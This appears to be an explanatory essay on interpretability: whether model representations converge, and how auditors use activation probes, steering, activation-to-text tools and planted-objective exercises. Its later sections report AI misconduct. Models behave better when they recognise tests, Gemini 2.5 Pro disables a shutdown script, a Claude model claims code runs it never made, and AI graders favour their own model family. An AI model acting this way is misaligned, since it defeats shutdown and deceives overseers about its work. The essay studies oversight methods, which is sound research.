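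In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a broader version, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that as networks grow, their representations become more alike, even between image models and text models, because all of them approach the same statistical model of reality. To test this, researchers can give photographs to one model and the matching captions to another. If the models represent the world similarly, two photographs with similar representations in the first model should have captions with similar representations in the second.

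Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can score higher on such tests by chance alone, for two reasons:

- Some measures compare the whole layout of the representations at once. Even for unrelated representations, their scores rise with the number of dimensions, so wider models look more alike. Measures that only compare each item's nearest neighbours largely avoid this. With 1,001 items and 10 neighbours each, unrelated models share 1 percent of neighbours on average, whatever their width.
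- Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers offer 144 pairs, while two with 48 layers offer 2,304, so deeper models have more chances of a high score.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items so that captions no longer belonged to their photographs, and reran the whole procedure each time, including the choice of the best match. They counted only similarity above the level that shuffled items typically reached. After this correction, the rise in overall similarity largely disappeared. The models still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were.

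Two later papers question how conclusive this is. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the correction for choosing the best match can remove the rise in overall similarity, so models may still be converging overall. They also point out that the hypothesis claims a very strong form of agreement, but the evidence for it, shared neighbours, shows only a weak form. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between local and overall similarity is hard to interpret.

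Even if representations converge, the computations that use them may not. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their representations were most alike while they processed the input, before they settled on an answer. The paper compares this to mammals, whose early visual systems resemble each other far more than their systems for planning and movement do. The models' representations were also most alike on hard problems where their reasoning failed. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, trained models scored 0.612 and untrained ones 0.864, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from shared architecture and that training made the models less alike.

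The clock and pizza algorithms illustrate the same gap on a small scale, since comparing their embeddings alone could not distinguish them. Convergence will make models readable only if they also agree on procedures, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

Convergence between models would also help people only if the models converged on human concepts. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a test of this. If brains share the representation that models are approaching, larger and more competent models should resemble brain activity more closely. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic doubt that models may agree because they learned the same spurious correlations, without representing the same things.

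Hewitt and colleagues expect superhuman systems to widen the gap between human and machine concepts, and reject the idea that larger models will close it automatically. The gap may have seemed to narrow while machines were catching up with people, but superhuman systems do things that people don't yet know how to do. That is a good reason to expect more unknown concepts, but not to think that people couldn't learn them.

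### Too large to summarise?

A model could have too many concepts for people to understand it, even if each one were familiar. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay for AI Frontiers. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph long, less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be at least a billion times smaller than the model. If a model could be compressed that much, Hendrycks argues, engineers could probably have built a much smaller one in the first place.

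Hendrycks quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem long ago. A short explanation also has to leave out the rare cases that no simple rule covers, and those are often the dangerous ones. Hendrycks cites a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, as an example of how explanations fall short. After months of work, researchers found a group of components that seemed responsible for one task, but they did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

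A model's file size is a poor guide to how hard the model is to explain. One short formula accounts for nearly all of the variation in the modular addition network's logits, and one sentence can describe Haiku's table of one-digit sums. Large models presumably use many of their weights to store facts, and an analyst can explain how a model looks facts up without listing them all. But Hendrycks's argument is about tasks that lack simple rules like those of addition.

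Hubinger reports that Olah imagines translating a network into readable code that might be as long as the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines. Programmers can understand the part of the kernel they need, though nobody holds all of it in mind. Goodfire similarly argues that biologists have made sense of complex systems by studying them at several levels, and that AI researchers have an advantage because they can measure and change anything inside a model. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the comparison with biology is reasonable.

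Hendrycks accepts part of this reply. He recommends studying patterns across many neurons instead of single circuits, as meteorologists study weather systems without tracking every molecule, so he too thinks people can understand models at some level. The disagreement is about whether analysts should start from the smallest parts, and how much they miss if they don't.

A partial explanation can miss something very important, as happened in the chess puzzles where Leela's network found the right move and then dropped it. It is still useful if the analyst knows which cases it covers. A model's size is therefore a strong reason to doubt that one person could understand all of it, but a weak reason to doubt that people can understand a particular mechanism in it.

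*The limited upside of interpretability* makes a different argument, based on computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if the fastest way to find out what it will do is to let it run. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position millions of years ahead without working through every moment in between, but ecologists usually can't do this for an ecosystem. If advanced AI systems are more like ecosystems, even detailed knowledge of their circuits may not let people predict their behaviour.

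A commenter replied that rough predictions may still be easy. Nobody can predict AlphaZero's moves without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Irreducibility limits what people can do with an explanation, but they can still grasp the concepts in it, since people can understand the rules of a game completely without knowing how a match will end.

### New words for machine concepts

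If people lack a concept, they could try to learn it and name it. Hewitt and colleagues want researchers to coin words for machine concepts. They accept that ordinary language may already be able to describe any concept, but the description could be long and clumsy. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they could not form words like "houseboat". A useful new word has to be general enough for people to need it often and specific enough to tell them something. People must also be able to learn the concept with help, even if they would not have found it by themselves.

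To try this out, they added new words to a language model's vocabulary, training an embedding for each word on examples of preferred responses and leaving the model's existing weights unchanged. Two of the words stood for human concepts, response length and diversity. Using them in a prompt let people control the length of the model's answers and get more varied ones. A third word stood for the model's own idea of a good response. People can put this word in a prompt and study what the model writes.

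Only the third word names a machine concept, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. "ρ-set" is a more complete example, because Wu and colleagues introduced the term with a definition and an account of how the network uses such sets. New words can make unknown concepts easier to discuss and combine, but they can't help with a concept that no person can learn.

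### Explanations that no human reads

People may not need to understand an explanation if a computer can use it for them. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, looks for formal explanations, similar to mathematical proofs but less strict, that a computer could find and check. One proposed use is to explain a model's behaviour on its training data and then test whether the same explanation accounts for its behaviour on a new input. If it doesn't, the model may be producing its answer in a different way, and the computer can flag the answer.

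Compact proofs already work partly like this. Once Wu and colleagues turned their account of permutation networks into a program, the guarantee of accuracy held whether or not anyone understood ρ-sets. But people had found that account, and the networks were tiny. The Alignment Research Center's approach would need a computer to find such explanations for far larger models.

Hubinger suggests a less radical change, in which people interpret models with the help of AI systems. Interpretability might then keep improving as models surpass human ability, or at least level off, rather than fall as it does in Olah's curve. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* likewise predicts that alien concepts will hinder automated methods less than they hinder people who trace a model's reasoning themselves.

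These proposals are the only ones that would still work if some concepts were unknowable, but people still have to state what they want the computer to establish. This is easy if they want to establish the accuracy of a network that combines permutations, because everyone agrees on the right answers. It is much harder for a property such as honesty, which nobody has defined precisely enough for a computer to check.

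## What this means for auditing more capable systems

Auditors check a model for dangerous tendencies, usually before its release. They can learn a lot by watching it perform tasks, but some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use and behave better in tests, so auditors also examine the model's internals. How much of its algorithm they have to recognise depends on whether they want to detect a property named in advance, explain a behaviour already flagged, or show that nothing harmful is present.

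### Detecting a property named in advance

To detect a property, auditors need examples of it more than an account of how the model computes it. A common method is to average the model's activations over texts that involve the property, then subtract their average over similar texts that don't. Suppose two activations average 5 and 2 on texts in which a speaker lies, and 1 and 2 on texts in which the speaker is honest. The difference is (4, 0). To score a new text, the auditor multiplies each activation by the matching number in the difference and adds the results, so activations of 4 and 7 score 16, while 1 and 7 score 4. In a technique called steering, auditors subtract the same difference from the activations while the model runs, which weakens whatever the difference represents.

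In 2025, Anthropic's researchers used steering on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a case Google DeepMind's interpretability team recounts in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero, because the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When the researchers subtracted a direction for this evaluation awareness, the model misbehaved at a rate of about 8 percent. They did not need to know how the model recognises a test, and Barez and colleagues note that the experiment does not fully explain it.

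Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, show how such methods became part of its audits. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented" with interpretability as a practical tool for investigating Claude Opus 4.6. By April, it was monitoring activations on a large scale in transcripts from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. For that model and Claude Opus 4.7, it searched for preset concepts that people had named before anyone looked inside the models, such as deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, evaluation awareness and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

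Evaluation awareness has since received the most attention. In June, Anthropic reported that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. In November, an AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of the Claude Mythos 5.2 audit, and a second model scored them. The scores indicated that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and that this shaped a concrete choice, in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 percent for Claude Opus 5, an earlier model. LessWrong forum user cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment suggests that suppressing the awareness and rerunning the tests could reveal this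 effect.

Auditors can detect a property produced by an unfamiliar mechanism if it leaves the same trace as their examples. But a detector learns only the forms of the property that those examples cover. DeepMind's team notes that a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions could pass its tests and still miss strategic deception. The team also built detectors from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. It hoped these readable features would make the detectors more reliable on unfamiliar kinds of text, but they mostly did not.

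### Explaining a behaviour that someone has flagged

Auditors have to find the cause of a behaviour to explain it, so they need to know more about the algorithm. An unfamiliar mechanism is a serious problem here because auditors may accept a familiar explanation that happens to fit, as analysts did with the clock algorithm.

Some behaviours can be explained without looking inside the model. DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems in a test, sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and comply with the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. The team had planned to use interpretability tools if necessary,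 but did not go on to use them.

This worked because the written reasoning was informative, but auditors can't rely on that. Haiku incorrectly described how it did addition, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes that model as among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

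*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a tool that translates activations into text. One copy of a language model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to carry much of the same information. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

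Those checks matter because the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true or easy to interpret. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical essay, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the describing model may invent thoughts the audited model never had. When a concept has no name, the describing model might also paraphrase it at length or use the nearest familiar word, which a reader could easily take literally.

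In the September audit of Mythos 5.1, a Claude-based investigator used this tool on transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, most of them from an early version of the model. The investigator looked for places where the model's internal state differed from what the model wrote or went beyond what its behaviour showed. In one chat, the model, which had no means of running code, rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new version won decisively "in my runs". At those words, the tool described the model as inventing the experiment and said it "never actually ran it in the session".

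Anyone who knew the model could not run code could tell that the claim was false. The readout added evidence that the model represented it as false, which points to fabrication rather than confusion. In other transcripts, the model wrote at length about whether to take a harmful action even though the readout suggested it had already decided. Anthropic grouped the findings into ten patterns, said they were consistent with earlier models, and judged that none indicated a significant misalignment concern. All ten are familiar from human conduct, such as leaving out an important caveat or acting as if someone had given permission. But the tool produces only words, so this is little evidence about whether the model also has states people have no words for.

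### Searching for a planted objective

Auditors may also suspect that something is wrong without knowing what. To practise for this, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an exercise in 2025 in which a "red team" deliberately gave a model an alignment problem and several "blue teams" of other researchers had to work out what it was. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, describes the exercise in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) and gives a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task as an example of such a problem.

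According to Barez and colleagues, the red team planted the objective by fine-tuning, or further training a finished model. The blue teams did not know the objective and used different techniques, so the researchers could compare the techniques. Several teams succeeded, and some used interpretability tools productively. DeepMind's team also counts extracting a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders, although it stopped prioritizing research on them.

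The exercise is better evidence than a demonstration on a circuit that the analysts chose themselves, because the blue teams could have failed and the red team knew the right answer. However, several methods were available, so the result does not show that the interpretability tools were necessary. The objective also had to be one that people could state, because the red team had to describe it to plant it and the judges needed that description to recognise a correct answer. The exercise therefore tests whether auditors can find a hidden objective they would understand, but not how they would do with one for which people have no concept.

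Later versions use AI agents as auditors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with their tool outperformed other agents at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. The agents could succeed even without access to the model's training data, so they didn't need to find the problem in the texts used to plant it. But someone had again chosen the problem in advance. A harder test would judge auditors by how well they predict the model's choices in new situations. Auditors could then get credit for understanding an objective they couldn't name, much as the grandmasters could find AlphaZero's moves without a definition of its concepts.

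### Showing that nothing harmful is present

An auditor who finds deception in a model needs to understand only the part involved. But showing that a model contains nothing harmful requires accounting for everything that could affect its behaviour, so one unfamiliar mechanism is enough to make the attempt fail.

For researchers who want such a guarantee, Barez and colleagues recommend what they call ambitious interpretability, the attempt to understand a model completely. They also note that its results still come mainly from small, controlled settings. For example, the compact proofs for permutations covered only tiny networks whose correct outputs were known.

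Neel Nanda, who runs DeepMind's interpretability team, once hoped to reverse-engineer models fully but no longer expects it. In a 2025 interview quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said he saw no realistic world in which researchers understand enough to give "robust guarantees". The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, summarises a more modest hope of picking up 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time and filling the gaps with other techniques.

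Repeated checks help auditors find concepts they sometimes overlook, but not concepts their tools can't express. Suppose that 90 percent of concepts are detectable, and that auditors have a 90 percent chance of noticing each of these whenever the model uses it. They would then have an 81 percent chance of noticing a randomly chosen concept on its first use. After three independent uses of each concept, they would have noticed 99.9 percent of the detectable concepts but none of the others, so the total could never rise above 90 percent.

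### The 2027 goal and DeepMind's turn

Amodei's essay set Anthropic the more ambitious goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He compared the long-term aim to a medical scan that would reveal a model's weaknesses, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He was willing to bet that interpretability would reach that aim within five to ten years, but worried that very powerful AI might arrive first.

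In December 2025, DeepMind's team announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. It now works on problems that could matter for the safety of future systems and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for those problems. Finding a planted objective is one such task. The team tries simple methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) supports this approach with the Sonnet 4.5 case, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

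The team does not rule out reaching complete understanding with more time, and wants part of the field to keep working on it, though its members disagree about how large that part should be. One commenter replied that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, so demanding practical results may steer researchers away from them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that if interpretability methods have to compete with low-effort behavioural tests, the work that survives will be the work that does best in that comparison, whether or not it produces understanding. This would be another selection effect, favouring useful results instead of familiar algorithms.

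Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability differ less in practice than on paper. Anthropic's 2026 audits combine partial readouts with behavioural tests, much as DeepMind's team recommends. By November 2026, a survey by Barez and colleagues listed this pragmatic approach among the field's six main research orientations. Their ratings, which are judgements rather than measurements, put it high on scalability and medium on robustness to deception, and put ambitious interpretability low on scalability and high on robustness.

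As of December 2026, the published audits do not show that Anthropic has reached Amodei's goal. For Mythos 5.1, behavioural monitoring found the suspicious transcripts and interpretability helped to explain them. The analysis gives no estimate of how many problems the readouts miss or how often the readouts are wrong, so nobody can say whether they detect most problems. In summer 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not because of findings from the readouts.

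### Flagging the unusual and measuring the remainder

Auditors could check whether a model's internal activity is normal without interpreting its algorithm. They would record activations on inputs they trust and flag any new input whose activations are far from these. For example, if an activation averages 10 on trusted inputs with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 18 is four standard deviations away, so they would flag it even without knowing what the activation represents. The Alignment Research Center's proposal is more demanding because it compares explanations of the model's behaviour instead of its activations.

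Anomaly detection could flag an unfamiliar mechanism because it does not require a name for what it finds. But unusual activity may be harmless, and a harmful mechanism that was already active on the trusted inputs would look normal. Auditors would also still have to explain the flagged behaviour. If one in a thousand harmless conversations causes a false alarm, a million harmless conversations would produce about a thousand false alarms. There is also much less evidence for this approach than for detectors of named concepts. Barez and colleagues list anomaly detection among the pragmatic techniques, but their example of what to monitor is a model's written reasoning, not its activations.

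Another proposal is to measure how much of a model an explanation leaves out. This worked well in small networks as a test of both the Fourier and ρ-set accounts.

Remainders are harder to interpret in large models. DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and researchers found designs whose features reproduced a model's activations with less error. The team could not say how low the error had to be, or what an auditor could conclude from a reduced but nonzero error. An explanation can also be wrong and still leave a small remainder, as could have happened with the straight line that closely fit Haiku's character count. A rare but dangerous behaviour might also account for very little of the variation. The remainder is therefore more useful as a sign that an explanation is incomplete than as proof that it is good enough.

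### Training models to be easier to read

Developers could train models to have simpler internals instead of interpreting whatever training produces. Barez and colleagues describe methods that force most weights to zero, allow only a few features to be active at once, or limit the connections that attention can make. Fewer connections leave an analyst with less to trace. If every neuron takes input from 1,000 others, a billion paths lead to each neuron from three layers back, compared with 125 if every neuron takes input from only five.

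Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether these methods can ever lead to complete understanding. Developers would also have to accept any loss of capability that the restrictions cause. A method that works on a small model helps an audit only if the model people use was trained in the same way.

Simpler networks do not necessarily use more familiar algorithms. The transformer with constant attention learned the pizza algorithm instead of the more familiar clock, and researchers proposed three rival explanations even for the permutation networks, which had no attention at all. Researchers can also train a network to follow a particular program, as Gupta and colleagues did to make their test networks, but they have to know the algorithm beforehand, so they can't do this for tasks that nobody knows how to program.

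### AI systems as analysts

Using AI analysts is the only one of these proposals already in practice on some of the most capable models, as the audits of Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 show. AI analysts can read far more transcripts than people can and may recognise patterns that people would miss. However, as with published circuits, a plausible description may come partly from what the AI expects to find.

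Barez and colleagues warn that an AI analyst can repeat a mistake across everything it examines, and may report mainly positive results or explanations likely to please people. Among other safeguards, they suggest that human experts check a random sample, for example 5 percent. This would catch common errors but could easily miss rare ones. If 20 of 1,000 explanations are wrong, a random sample of 50 will miss all of them about 35 percent of the time. They therefore also recommend causal tests and trials on mechanisms people have already explained.

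An AI analyst may also be too lenient when it audits a system from its own model family. Anthropic tested this by asking Claude models to grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, telling them either that Claude had written the transcript or that another company's model had. Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias in favour of Claude, although the bias was only 0.1 points on a ten-point scale.

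The test measured leniency, but it did not measure whether Claude can correctly describe another Claude model's internal states. In the audit of Mythos 5.1, one model turned activations into text, a Claude-based investigator decided which passages mattered, and Claude sorted the findings into patterns before people reviewed them. If the first model had replaced an unfamiliar concept with a familiar word, the reviewers would have read an ordinary sentence with no sign that anything was missing.
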